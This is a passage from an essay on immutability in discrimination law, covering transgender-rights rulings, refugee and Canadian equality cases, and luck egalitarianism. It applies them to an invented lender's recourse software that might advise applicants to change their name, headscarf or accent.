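The most prominent recent argument about immutability concerns transgender people. In *Skrmetti*, six justices upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to help them live in a gender different from their sex. The majority held that the law sorts patients by age and medical purpose, neither of which calls for heightened scrutiny, so the Court didn't decide whether transgender status is a suspect ground. *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny* (Redburn, 2025) reports that most lower federal courts that had considered the question had decided that it is.

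Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued in a separate opinion that laws classifying people by transgender status should not get the closer review that courts give to laws classifying people by race or sex. In her view, transgender status differs from race and sex because nobody can definitively ascertain it at birth. Some of the plaintiffs had felt distress about their sex from early childhood and others only from puberty. She also notes that some people "detransition", meaning they come to identify again with the gender that matches their sex, and argues that transgender people are too varied to form a discrete group. In future cases, Barrett would require a history of discrimination in the law itself, as opposed to private prejudice.

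Barrett's requirement that a trait be detectable at birth departs from *Frontiero*, where Brennan wrote about what determines a trait. A hereditary illness that first appears at forty is an accident of birth in Brennan's sense, even though a doctor might see no sign of it when the person is born. The age at which the plaintiffs noticed their distress therefore doesn't settle whether they were responsible for it or could have prevented it. Michael Dorf, in Verdict's *The Roberts Court Puts a Velvet Glove on the Iron Fist* (2025), adds that a conflict with the sex assigned at birth defines transgender status, so it makes little sense to disqualify that status because nobody can see it at birth.

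*Deconstructing Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights* (Khalilzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest reply, applying the birth test to groups that courts already protect. Religious converts would fail it, as would many noncitizens. Barrett's defenders can answer both examples, because courts usually decide religious cases under the First Amendment and Barrett calls alienage "a unique category". But a rule that requires a special explanation for each exception is at least a poor description of the existing cases.

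On detransition, Khalilzadeh cites a study in which 82.5% of people who had detransitioned gave at least one outside pressure, such as family or stigma, as a reason, and only 2.4% gave doubt about their gender identity. On this view, much detransition happens because pressure changes how people live, while their identity stays the same. The figures are weak support for this view because the survey covered only people who identified as transgender when they answered it, which excluded anyone who no longer did. A stronger reply is that the Court has not previously required a trait to be unchanging in every member of a group. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which recognised same-sex marriage, it described sexual orientation as immutable, although some people's attractions change during their lives.

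Tennessee's statute, as Redburn reports, defines sex as a person's "immutable characteristics of the reproductive system", based on anatomy and genetics at birth. A fact about a particular past date can't change. An applicant's income on the day they applied, for example, stays the same even if they earn more later. Sex in the statute's sense therefore can't change, whatever happens to a person's body later, but the definition doesn't settle whether anatomy and genetics at birth are the right facts to record for a given purpose.

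Some critics think the argument about immutability matters less than it seems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence* (2025) criticizes Barrett from the right, arguing that a test based on past legal discrimination all but makes gay people a suspect class. If so, a group's legal history could matter more than whether its defining trait is immutable. *Skrmetti's Mistake*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further, contending that choosing in advance which groups to protect more than others itself violates equal protection. That would make the immutability test unnecessary, but courts would need another way to avoid examining every income threshold and driving age as closely as they examine a racial rule.

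Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Skrmetti* also argues that transgender status is quasi-suspect, without claiming that it is immutable. She relies on a history of discrimination that includes city bans on cross-dressing from 1843 onward, on the group's lack of political power, and on the fact that being transgender does not affect a person's ability to contribute to society. Brennan gave this last reason for separating sex from disability.

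### The 2026 decision on school sports

A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered state laws that keep transgender girls off girls' school sports teams. B.P.J., a student in West Virginia, had taken puberty blockers and then hormones, and claimed to have no athletic advantage over other girls as a result. On 30 June 2026 the Court upheld the laws.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion cites *Frontiero* as evidence of what "sex" meant when Congress passed Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, under which B.P.J. had also sued. The majority took Brennan's description of sex as "an immutable characteristic" as evidence that people in the early 1970s meant biological sex. Brennan had used the phrase to argue against treating men and women differently, but here it helped to uphold a rule that separates them. The two uses are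 consistent, since a trait can be immutable and also matter in sport. Calling a trait immutable therefore does not by itself determine whether a rule may treat people differently because of it.

On the constitutional claim, the majority agreed that the laws sort students by sex and applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that the laws pass this test because they substantially serve safety and fair competition. It did not decide which level of scrutiny applies to laws that sort people by transgender status, saying that the laws at issue would pass either rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny.

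Thomas would have decided the question. In a concurring opinion, he describes the group as people with gender dysphoria, the medical term for distress at a mismatch between gender identity and sex, and calls the condition "a mutable mental state" that psychiatrists treat. On this view, the condition is unlike race, sex and national origin, which are immutable. The argument depends on treating gender dysphoria and transgender status as the same thing. The majority in *Skrmetti*, which Thomas joined, distinguished them. It noted that only some transgender people have gender dysphoria, and it upheld Tennessee's law partly because excluding a diagnosis is different from excluding transgender people. A patient whose distress eases after treatment may be just as transgender as before, so the fact that dysphoria can change doesn't show that transgender status can change.

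Three justices, led by Sotomayor, dissented on the constitutional claim. They repeated in a footnote that transgender status is quasi-suspect, but their main argument did not depend on it. They accepted that males generally have an athletic advantage. They objected that the state had refused any exception for an identifiable group, transgender girls who never went through male puberty, even though no court had determined whether that group has the advantage. They would have sent the case back for a court to decide that question. The majority answered that under intermediate scrutiny a rule has to fit in general, and that states need not make exceptions for particular athletes or small groups.

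This disagreement about exceptions matters for any government that sorts people with a statistical model, because a model also generalises. Sotomayor quotes the legal scholar Mary Anne Case's finding that nearly every sex-based rule the Court struck down in the last quarter of the twentieth century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate", so being right about most women was not enough to save those rules. The majority confined much of its reasoning to sport, and said that employment and education often require the government to treat people without regard to sex.

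### If a state ran the lender

If a state agency ran the invented lender, whose rule awards points for each year of age, it would need only a rational basis for those points under *Murgia*. Evidence that older borrowers repay more reliably would probably be enough. The applicant would be unlikely to win a constitutional case about age, but advice software would still have to hold age fixed.

If the agency refused all lawfully resident noncitizens, a court would apply strict scrutiny and the agency would probably lose. An adviser could still truthfully, and perhaps usefully, tell a noncitizen who was eligible for citizenship that naturalising would reverse the refusal. But that wouldn't defend the agency in a lawsuit, just as New York's offer of aid to students who sought citizenship didn't save its law. The doctrine governs how the state may treat noncitizens as a group, not whether one of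 them can or should become a citizen.

A private lender faces neither kind of scrutiny, because the Fourteenth Amendment doesn't apply to private conduct. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies instead. It forbids age discrimination but allows statistically sound scoring systems to consider age, provided they don't count it against elderly applicants, defined in the regulations as those 62 or older. A rule that favors older applicants, as this one does, could therefore be lawful. The Act also requires lenders to give their reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require them to tell applicants what to change.

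## Traits a person should not have to change

People can give up a religion, yet few people think an employer or a government may demand it. Courts in the United States and Canada have explained this by widening "immutable" to include traits a person could change but should not have to. An influential early statement of the idea comes from refugee law, where judges must decide what they can expect a person who fears persecution to do to stay safe.

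### The taxi driver who could change jobs

To qualify as a refugee, a person must fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group". The treaty this definition comes from doesn't define the last term. In *Matter of Acosta* (1985), the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the U.S. Department of Justice, had to interpret it. Acosta had driven a taxi in San Salvador as a member of a drivers' cooperative. Guerrillas threatened the drivers for refusing to join work stoppages, and Acosta argued that the drivers were a particular social group.

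The Board applied a standard rule of interpretation, reading a general term in a list in line with the specific terms beside it. It reasoned that race, religion, nationality and political opinion are all characteristics that a person either can't change or should not have to change because they are "so fundamental to individual identity or conscience". Members of a particular social group must therefore share a characteristic of the same kind. It might be innate, such as sex or colour, or a shared past experience, such as having been a military leader. The Board called all of these characteristics immutable, including religion and political opinion.

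Acosta lost on this point because the drivers could have escaped the threats by changing jobs or joining the stoppages. The Board said that refugee law does not guarantee anyone the job of their choice. Its suggestion that the drivers could have joined the stoppages is harder to accept, because a driver who refused for reasons of conscience would have had a much better claim under the Board's own test. Acosta, however, had not shown that his refusal or the threats were politically motivated. So whether a person should have to make a change can depend on why they refuse, which a label on the feature doesn't record.

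The *Acosta* test is no longer enough by itself. The Board of Immigration Appeals also requires that a group have clear limits and that society see it as distinct. *Matter of M-E-V-G-* (2014) gave the second requirement its present name, "social distinction". *Death of the Particular Social Group* (Nanasi, 2021) found that the Board had recognised only two new groups in more than a decade under these extra requirements, and that attorneys general in the first Trump administration had overturned both.

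### What a person is and what a person does

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a similar test in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Ward* (1993). Patrick Ward belonged to the Irish National Liberation Army (INLA), a paramilitary group that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. He was guarding hostages when the INLA ordered them killed, and he let them go. The INLA sentenced him to death, and he sought refuge in Canada.

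Justice Gérard La Forest described three kinds of social group that refugee law protects:

- groups with an innate or unchangeable characteristic, such as gender, linguistic background or sexual orientation;
- groups whose members associate by choice, for reasons so fundamental to their human dignity that nobody should force them to stop, such as human rights activists;
- groups whose members once shared a voluntary status, which they can't change now because it is in the past.

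INLA membership didn't qualify because members could leave, and La Forest thought they could give up violence without losing their human dignity. Ward could still base his claim on political opinion, because freeing the hostages expressed a belief about how far people may go for a political cause.

La Forest also suggested a simpler test, "what one is against what one does". The test works for the taxi driver but not for religion, much of which consists of things people do, such as praying, fasting or covering their hair. To protect religious practice, a court has to say that some reasons for acting matter more than others. La Forest did this when he accepted human rights activism and rejected paramilitary membership.

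### Changes that cost too much

Canada's constitution forbids discrimination on a list of grounds that includes race, religion, sex, age and disability, and courts can add "analogous" grounds. A gay couple challenged a law that reserved a pensioner's spousal allowance for opposite-sex couples in the Supreme Court of Canada case *Egan v. Canada* (1995). Justice La Forest accepted sexual orientation as an analogous ground because it is "unchangeable or changeable only at unacceptable personal costs". The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Egan v. Canada (1995)* notes that he acknowledged controversy over whether sexual orientation has a biological basis. He didn't have to resolve it, because the trait qualified either way. The couple still lost, because showing that a law uses a protected ground is only the first step in proving unlawful discrimination.

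Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé took a different approach in *Egan*. According to the International Commission of Jurists, she thought that a distinction is more likely to be discriminatory when the group it affects is more vulnerable and the trait is more fundamental to "our popular conception of 'personhood'". Relying on the popular conception is risky, though, because a minority may need protection precisely when most people don't see why its way of life matters.

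The fullest Canadian statement is in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), which the Caring Society's *Book of Authorities* reprints. The Indian Act let members of a band vote in its elections only if they ordinarily lived on the reserve. Fewer than a third of the Batchewana Band's registered members lived there. Justices Beverley McLachlin and Michel Bastarache, writing for five of the nine judges, said that the grounds of discrimination listed in the Charter are personal characteristics that are immutable or changeable only at "unacceptable cost to personal identity". They described religion as "constructively immutable", meaning the law treats it as if it could not change.

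The judges applied this to band members who lived off the reserve, though they did not think an ordinary decision about where to live would qualify. For band members, the decision affects their ties to ancestral land and community. Many also had little real choice, because reserves often lacked housing and jobs and earlier laws had expelled some people from their bands. The Court struck out the residence rule, with a delay of eighteen months. A database would record both kinds of residence as an address, so a single label for that column would treat an ordinary house move and a return to the reserve as the same kind of change.

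McLachlin and Bastarache also framed their test as whether the government has a legitimate interest in expecting people to change in order to receive equal treatment. This version focuses on whoever demands the change, and it can give a different answer from a test of how hard the change is for the person. Leaving the INLA might be agonising for a committed member, but a government has good reason to expect it. Most men could easily shave off a moustache, yet a government would have no good reason to make that a condition of a pension. Such a rule would be foolish, though it's doubtful that moustaches belong on a list with race and religion. The judges wanted such a list partly to keep trivial claims out of court.

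Low income is a harder case because it can be very hard to escape. ABlawg (2013), a Canadian law blog, quotes a ruling that poverty is not an analogous ground of discrimination because poor people are not linked by shared personal characteristics. Even without that reasoning, the hypothetical applicant would have trouble objecting to the lender's use of income, because a lender has an obvious interest in whether a borrower can repay, and earning more would not normally require the applicant to give up anything central to who they are.

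In the United States, the best-known version of the argument is Judge William Norris's concurring opinion in *Watkins v. United States Army* (1989). The Army had refused to re-enlist Sergeant Perry Watkins because he was gay. A federal appeals court ruled for him on the narrow ground that the Army had known this for years and kept him anyway. Norris would have gone further and held the Army's policy unconstitutional.

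Norris argued that the Supreme Court had never required strict immutability. He pointed out that noncitizens can naturalise and that people can often hide their national origin by changing their names or customs. He offered two readings of the case law. The narrower is that a trait is effectively immutable if changing it would be very difficult or traumatic. The broader is that a trait is immutable if it is so central to a person's identity that it would be "abhorrent" for government to penalise them for refusing to change it, however easy the change might be.

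His example supports the broader reading. If medicine developed a cheap and painless way to change skin colour, racial discrimination would still be unconstitutional. The difficulty of changing race therefore can't be the whole reason for protecting people from racial discrimination.

### Why some choices deserve protection

In *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), the legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan sets two conditions for a protected ground. It must divide people into groups, at least one of which is substantially and persistently worse off than another, and it must be either immutable or a valuable choice. The first condition excludes dog ownership, because dog owners are not a disadvantaged group. Religion can meet the second even though people can leave it, because it is a valuable choice. In Khaitan's view, discrimination law exists to secure what people need to live well, including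 self-respect and a range of worthwhile options. Someone who can get a job only by abandoning their faith has lost one of those options.

Sophia Moreau, in *What Is Discrimination?* (2010), gives a reason that depends less on disadvantage between groups. She argues that people are entitled to "deliberative freedoms", meaning freedoms to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as their race or religion as burdens. A Muslim woman choosing a career should not have to work out which employers will tolerate her headscarf. On this view, an employer that hires her only after she takes it off has still wronged her, because she had to weigh her religion against the job. But nobody is entitled to ignore every trait. A person who wants to borrow money has to consider their income, so Moreau's account needs a further argument about which traits people should not have to treat as burdens.

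Kenji Yoshino writes about pressure that leaves the trait itself in place. *Covering* (2006) distinguishes three demands that a society can make of a minority: to convert (give up the identity), to pass (hide it), or to cover (play it down). A Muslim employee who removes her headscarf at work has covered, even though she is still a Muslim and everyone may know it. The demand that Chastity Jones cut off her dreadlocks was also a demand to cover. A court that asks only whether people can change their race will miss this kind of pressure. Yoshino doesn't think all such pressure is wrong, but he wants those who apply it to give their reasons. This resembles the question about legitimate interests in *Corbiere*.

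### Jessica Clarke's case against both tests

Jessica Clarke's *Against Immutability* (2015) criticises both the accident-of-birth test described earlier and the newer idea of traits that people should not have to change. Her subject is employment discrimination. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The older test protects people from being penalised for traits they can't change, because they are not to blame for them.
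2. Courts that use it must therefore decide which traits people are to blame for.
3. The newer test adds traits that are too important for anyone to ask a person to change.
4. Courts that use it must therefore decide which traits are important.
5. They must also keep making judgements about blame, because people with traits that don't seem important enough are protected only if they couldn't help having them.
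6. Employment discrimination law should target unreasonable and systemic bias, and judgements about blame and importance distract from that.
7. So courts should not use either test to decide which traits the law protects.

Obesity shows the problem with asking whether people are to blame for a trait. In a 2015 Jotwell review of the article, Elizabeth Weeks Leonard notes that weight can depend on body chemistry, and that income, education and access to healthy food limit people's choices about diet and exercise. A court can't judge well whether an obese job applicant could have been thinner, and the answer would not show whether the employer had a good reason to care about the applicant's weight.

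Importance is hard to use as a test because people disagree about it. Leonard gives the example that sexual orientation may be central to one person's identity, while a religious belief that rejects homosexuality may be central to another's. A court that protects some choices because they are fundamental also implies that other choices are less worthy, which can add to the stigma. Someone with a criminal record fares badly under both tests, because people may blame them for the crime and few would call the record a valued part of their identity. Yet employers might be excluding people with records from work they could do well.

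Clarke prefers to extend protection step by step, as legislatures, courts and companies identify particular forms of systemic bias. The CROWN Acts are a good example because they name the protected hairstyles, so courts don't have to decide how much a hairstyle means to the person who wears it.

One reply is that the newer test requires less ranking than Clarke suggests. The majority in *Corbiere* insisted that a ground, once recognised, is always a ground, so a court that has accepted religion doesn't have to ask how much a particular believer's faith matters to them. But a court still has to rank traits when it decides which grounds to recognise. Clarke's alternative requires judgement too, since somebody must decide which biases are unreasonable, but that judgement concerns the employer's reasons and evidence, which courts are better equipped to examine than the worth of people's choices.

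The strongest reply is that sometimes we have to ask whether a person should have to change. Refusing asylum to the taxi driver in *Acosta* amounted to telling him to find other work. Software that recommends changes raises the same question, because it also tells people to change something. Clarke may therefore be right that immutability is a poor guide to whom the law should protect from discrimination, but whether a person should have to change is still the right question to ask about advice.

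### When software recommends the change

Suppose the invented lender adds software that rates the application form together with a recorded interview. The software learned from past borrowers, few of whom resembled the applicant, who has a foreign name, wears a headscarf and speaks with an accent. It can add up to 0.52 points to the score but gives this applicant none, so the total stays at 0.49. Tests show what would raise it:

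| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Use a different name | 0.12 |
| Remove the headscarf | 0.22 |
| Lose the accent | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.52 |

Together these changes bring the score to 1.01, the same as earning 8,000 more and taking ten points off the debt ratio. All of them are possible, although an adult may find it very hard to lose an accent. In recourse research they count as "actionable", and a search for the easiest plan will favour them. If the search measures effort in time and money, removing a headscarf takes neither and has the same effect on the score as earning another 5,500 a year. The search might produce a plan in which the applicant removes the headscarf, changes their name and earns 4,250 more.

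A designer could try to prevent this by assigning a very high penalty to removing the headscarf, but that works only while there is another way to qualify. In the version of the case where the applicant looks after a parent and can't earn more, reducing the debt ratio to 15% brings the score to 0.79, and removing the headscarf brings it to 1.01. Without the headscarf change, the applicant could qualify only by changing both their name and their accent. Even if those changes also carry very high penalties, the search will still recommend one of the plans, because it picks the workable plan with the lowest total penalty, however high that total is. To rule out a change, the designer has to remove it from the set of permitted changes.

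A lender that recommends a change also makes it a condition of the loan, so it needs a reason for the change, and the fact that a borrower could make it, even easily, is not one. Norris's example of the painless treatment for skin colour illustrates this. A lender can defend asking for fewer missed payments, because they bear on whether a borrower will repay, but it has no comparable interest in what a borrower wears on their head.

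Wearing a headscarf has no effect on a person's ability to repay a loan, even if the lender's records show that people who wear one repaid less often. Software that relied on this pattern would be using religious dress as a proxy for reliability. *Corbiere* describes using such personal characteristics in place of merit as "illegitimate and demeaning". If the difference in repayment came from income, for instance, the lender could look at income directly, which it already does.

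Removing the headscarf from the permitted set stops the system from advising applicants to take it off, but the lender still penalizes them for wearing it. If the lender also removed name and accent from the set, no permitted change would alter the prediction for the applicant who cares for a parent. The better remedy is to change the scoring rule. If the lender stopped scoring headscarves and gave everyone the 0.22 points, this applicant could qualify by reducing the debt ratio alone.

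Asking applicants what they are willing to change, as Budde and colleagues propose, doesn't solve the problem either. An applicant who badly needs the money may say they would take off the headscarf. That shows how much they need the loan, but it doesn't give the lender a reason to ask.

The purpose of a decision can also make a demand reasonable. A borrower's accent is irrelevant to a lender, but a telephone helpline needs callers to understand its staff. American guidance on employment discrimination lets an employer base a decision on an accent only if the accent materially interferes with the job. An interview tool for the helpline could reasonably advise a candidate to speak more slowly, but telling the candidate to lose their accent would demand much more than the job requires.

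*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes systems that group people by mouse movements or web traffic, as well as by familiar categories such as dog owners. Few people would call the way they move a mouse fundamental to their identity, so the tests in *Acosta* and *Corbiere* would not protect it. Wachter argues that such features can still be immutable in practice, because people don't know that the system uses them, can't understand them or can't rely on them to stay the same. She proposes paying more attention to whether people control the criteria for a decision. That would help with mouse movements, but it isn't enough to protect the headscarf, because the applicant has complete control over wearing it.

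The case is different when the adviser works for the person. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. If a job seeker asks a chatbot whether a different name would help, a truthful answer has to mention such evidence. The chatbot didn't create this bias, and keeping quiet would leave the job seeker to face it unknowingly. Suggesting a new name to someone who only asked for help with a CV's layout is harder to defend, because it adds to the pressure on people to play down their race. An employer can't justify having its own software suggest a new name, whether or not the applicant asks, because the employer can stop penalising the name.

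## Control and responsibility for facts that can change

Few people object when a lender asks about income or missed payments. Both can change, and borrowers usually have some control over them. Since the 1980s, philosophers who write about equality have argued over when this kind of control justifies holding someone solely responsible for a bad outcome, such as when a refused applicant could have paid on time and could earn more.

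### Luck and choice

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson named and rejected "luck egalitarianism", the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but that it may be fair if they are worse off through their own choices. She attributes this view to Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson, among others. Dworkin thinks people should have equal resources, Arneson thinks they should have equal opportunities to satisfy their preferences, and Cohen favors a mixture of the two.

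Dworkin divides luck into two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", as when someone buys a lottery ticket. Brute luck is how other risks turn out, as when someone goes blind from a genetic condition. Dworkin thinks justice requires compensation for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck. Insurance connects the two, because if the person who went blind could have insured against it but declined, being poorer as a result counts as option luck. Cohen draws a simpler line, between choice and luck, and calls it fundamental for an egalitarian.

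In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) describes two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources who gamble against each other for high stakes. One ends up rich and the other poor, and Arneson sees no injustice in that. But he thinks giving people the same options is not always enough, because people differ in how well they know their options, choose among them and persist with a choice. Someone who is worse at these things through no fault of their own needs better options to have an equal chance.

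### What "actionable" suggests

Arneson notices that "we are responsible for our preferences" can mean two things. It can mean that our preferences came about through factors entirely within our control, which he thinks is never true. Or it can mean that we could now do something to change them, at some cost. Facts in a loan application have the same ambiguity:

| Fact about the applicant | Could they have prevented it? | Can they change it now? |
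|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment through carelessness | Yes | No |
| Missed a payment through serious illness | No | No |
| Earns little because they prefer short hours | Yes | Yes |
| Earns little because their employer closed | No | Perhaps, by finding another job |
| Earns little because they care for a parent | Only by not caring | Only by caring less, unless someone helps |

"Actionable" refers only to the question in the last column. Even if an applicant could earn more in future, it doesn't follow that they should have been earning it already, as the row about the closed employer shows. But they may well take that meaning from a lender who writes "you could qualify by earning 8,000 more".

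*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) discusses a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor to qualify. Software that recommends risky eye surgery suggests that people who decline "have only themselves to blame". The recommendation may be accurate, since surgery might work, but it treats a risk the person could reasonably refuse as an ordinary chance to qualify.

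### Payments missed through illness

Suppose the invented applicant missed the older of the two payments while in hospital and forgot the recent one. If the lender ignored payments missed through bad brute luck, the score would rise from 0.49 to 0.99, and the lender would still refuse. If the applicant had been in hospital both times, the same rule would raise the score to 1.49, and the lender would approve. The lender's feature is only a count of missed payments, so it has the same value in both cases.

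Knowing about the illness might not settle the matter either. Some insurance policies cover loan repayments when the borrower is ill. If the applicant could have bought one and chose not to, Dworkin's rule seems to count the missed payments as option luck. Anderson objects that a family under pressure may be right to drop its insurance to pay for food. She calls this "the abandonment of the prudent", because people who made a sensible decision lose their claim to help.

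A luck egalitarian can soften the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. The farmer's choice hardly changes the risk of losing the crop, so most of any loss is brute luck. An applicant whose only affordable policy excluded most illnesses was in much the same position.

A missed payment caused by bad luck also may or may not help to predict future ones. If an applicant missed a payment while in hospital and has since recovered, it probably reveals little about the next two years, so even a lender that cares only about repayment has reason to ignore it. If the illness keeps coming back, the applicant is just as blameless but more likely to miss payments again. Luck egalitarians would say that this applicant should get help, but that doesn't mean the lender should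 provide it, least of all as a loan that the applicant may be unable to repay. As Anderson describes their view, the welfare state works like a giant insurance company, and taxpayers share the cost of bad luck.

### Income limited by caring for a parent

The applicant who looks after a parent can't work more hours while doing so, and scores only 0.79 even with the debt ratio cut to 15%. The applicant is legally free to stop looking after the parent and earn more, so it is unclear whether the low income is a choice.

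Anderson mainly criticizes Eric Rakowski here, the strictest of the luck egalitarians she discusses. As she reads him, he thinks caring for relatives is a way of life that people take up from conviction, so they can't expect others to pay for it. She argues that milder versions have much the same problem, because they also treat the carer's poverty as the result of a voluntary choice. Most of these carers are women, and many end up poor or dependent on a partner's wage because they did what they were morally obliged to do, a result she calls "egalitarianism for egoists alone".

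Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* (2005) concedes that luck egalitarians have relied too much on what markets happen to pay. He proposes that the state pay carers. He thinks this fits Dworkin's principle that people should bear the costs their choices impose on others, because carers save everyone else the cost of providing the care. An allowance of 5,250 a year would be enough to bring the applicant's score to 1.00. A search for recourse would miss this solution because the allowance depends on a legislature, not the applicant.

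Knight's reply works best where the state would otherwise have to look after the parent. If the state would have done nothing, the applicant's care doesn't save taxpayers any money, although the parent needs it just as much. Knight can still say that the care is valuable to society, but then the applicant deserves support because the work is worth doing, and whether they chose it no longer matters much.

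### Judging responsibility

Anderson also objects to asking who is at fault. Her starkest example is an uninsured driver who causes an accident through negligence. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, an ambulance crew that left him to die would do him no injustice. Knight answers that Dworkin, Arneson and others explicitly propose safety nets for imprudent people, and that even Rakowski accepts there may be good reasons to make health and accident insurance compulsory. A society could treat everyone who is injured and later bill negligent people who can afford it.

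That answers the charge of cruelty, but officials still have to judge people's conduct to decide who gets a bill. Anderson thinks such judgments are demeaning and intrusive. A lender that wanted to excuse unlucky applicants would have to ask how ill they were, whether they could have worked anyway and why they had no insurance. Making the questions optional would help only a little, because the lender might assume the worst about anyone who left them blank.

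Anderson's alternative, "democratic equality", guarantees all law-abiding citizens the social conditions of freedom, whatever choices they have made, but otherwise leaves them responsible for their own affairs. Knight objects that once everyone has this minimum, her theory does nothing about unchosen inequalities, however large. In the applicant's case, the theory might give grounds for objecting to the refusal if the applicant needs the car to get to work, but may give none if the car loan is a luxury.

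A deeper problem for luck egalitarians is that choices have causes that nobody chose. Perhaps the applicant forgot a payment because they are disorganised, and they are disorganised partly because of their upbringing. If people are never responsible for the results of causes they aren't responsible for, then nobody is responsible for anything, because the causes of what people do can be traced back to before they were born. Every inequality would then be bad luck, and most philosophers think luck egalitarianism would require equal outcomes. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* quotes Saul Smilansky's remark that someone who denies free will would consider Cohen's idea of "genuine choice" simply mistaken.

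One reply, from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined it. They require that the action come from a process that responds well enough to reasons, as ordinary deliberation does. The person must also have gone through a process of taking responsibility, so their history still matters. If a larger late fee would have made the applicant remember the payment, that is some evidence that they were responding to reasons. Another reply accepts part of the objection. People may be responsible for their choices and still have faced such different options that their choices justify little of the inequality between them.

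Fischer and Ravizza's account may well make the distinction between choice and luck defensible. But a lender can't apply it using only a list of payment dates, because it depends on how the borrower was thinking at the time and on their earlier life. So even if Anderson is wrong about justice, she has a good case against letting credit software decide who is to blame.

### Why people need recourse

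Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse without first settling who is to blame. They start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the last. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to support a family. A loan refusal upsets the whole plan, and the person can make a new one only if they know what would lead to a different decision.

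Banks, employers and public agencies make decisions about people throughout their lives, so people need to be able to count on recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavorable decision, in many different circumstances and not just after a single refusal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano compare recourse to friendship, which is valuable partly because a friend would still help if things went badly. For readers who, like Kant, put human dignity first, they also argue that recourse protects dignity if dignity rests on the ability to set goals and direct one's own life.

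Suppose the applicant spends a year following the lender's advice and reaches a score of 1.01, then finds the lender now requires 1.10. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that advice should either remain valid or carry an expiry date, and that an applicant who follows it in time should get the loan even if the rules have changed for others. An expiry date seems better for loans, because a lender may have raised its threshold after seeing more borrowers default.

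They also take seriously the worry that recourse burdens the people with the least time, energy and money to pursue it. The applicant who cares for a parent, for example, has no spare time to follow the lender's advice. These people can lose a great deal from one setback, so they are likely to need recourse often. They cite Jon Carnegie's 2007 study of New Jersey drivers, in which 42% of people whose licences had been suspended reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

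They answer in part that recourse already exists and favours the rich, who can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. They want to spread it more evenly and see no reason why this should stop anyone from tackling poverty directly. They would also let other people act for someone who can't, and limit how much effort the software may recommend. If even the easiest route exceeded the limit, the applicant would still see it, with a warning that it was probably too burdensome. The lender could then count how many people received the warning. A high count would suggest that the rules, rather than the applicants, need to change.

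The count is a good idea, but it depends on how the lender estimates effort. How much people differ in what they can change has to be measured. If the lender measures effort only in money, giving up the care of a parent might look free or even profitable, and the count would never include carers. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by what people are really able to do, following the capability approach developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. By that standard, a plan that the carer can't follow has no value, however small its changes look.

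### Browsers and mouse movements

Wachter's theory of artificial immutability also holds that the criteria for important decisions should be stable, transparent, supported by evidence and ethically acceptable, so that people can plan for them. As examples of criteria that fall short, she cites reports that lenders have judged borrowers by how fast they scroll through a website, and that job applicants did better if they applied through Chrome instead of a default browser such as Safari.

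Suppose the invented lender takes 0.10 points from anyone who applies using the browser that came with their computer. The applicant has followed the lender's advice and would otherwise score 1.01, but using that browser lowers the score to 0.91, and the lender refuses the loan. They could have installed another browser in five minutes, but they didn't know it mattered, so they had no more chance of changing it to get the loan than of changing their birthplace.

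Wachter lists five sources of artificial immutability. In the lender's case they might look like this:

- Opacity: the lender does not tell applicants that it scores their browser.
- Vagueness: it tells them that "online behaviour" counts, but not which behaviour or how much.
- Instability: it updates the software every month, and a different browser does best each time.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: it records tiny movements of the applicant's hand on the mouse, which the applicant doesn't notice and can't control.
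- Lack of a social concept: it groups applicants by a pattern of cursor timings that has no name and that nobody would recognise as a kind of person.

Wachter presents all five as ways of losing control. To control a feature in the sense that matters for planning, a person needs to be able to change it, to know that changing it would help, and to be able to rely on the result. Opacity, vagueness and invisibility take away the knowledge, instability takes away the reliability, and involuntariness takes away the ability. These problems need different remedies. The lender could remove opacity by publishing its rule, and instability by keeping the rule fixed until the applicant reapplies, but neither would help someone who can't stop their hand from shaking.

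Lacking a social concept for a group is different from lacking control over whether one belongs to it. If the lender gave every applicant a free program that moved the cursor in the favoured pattern, applicants could join the favoured group whenever they liked, although the group would still have no name. Height is the reverse case, because the concept is familiar but adults can do almost nothing to change their height. When a group has no name, its members lose the ability to recognise that they belong to it, find others in the same position and complain together, even if they could easily leave the group.

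Publishing the rule about browsers would also expose a weakness in it, because applicants would switch browsers and their choice of browser would no longer predict repayment. By contrast, an applicant who earns more to qualify also becomes better able to repay. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that the validity of the whole system is in doubt when people can easily change a proxy without changing what it stands for.

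### Wachter's proposal and its difficulties

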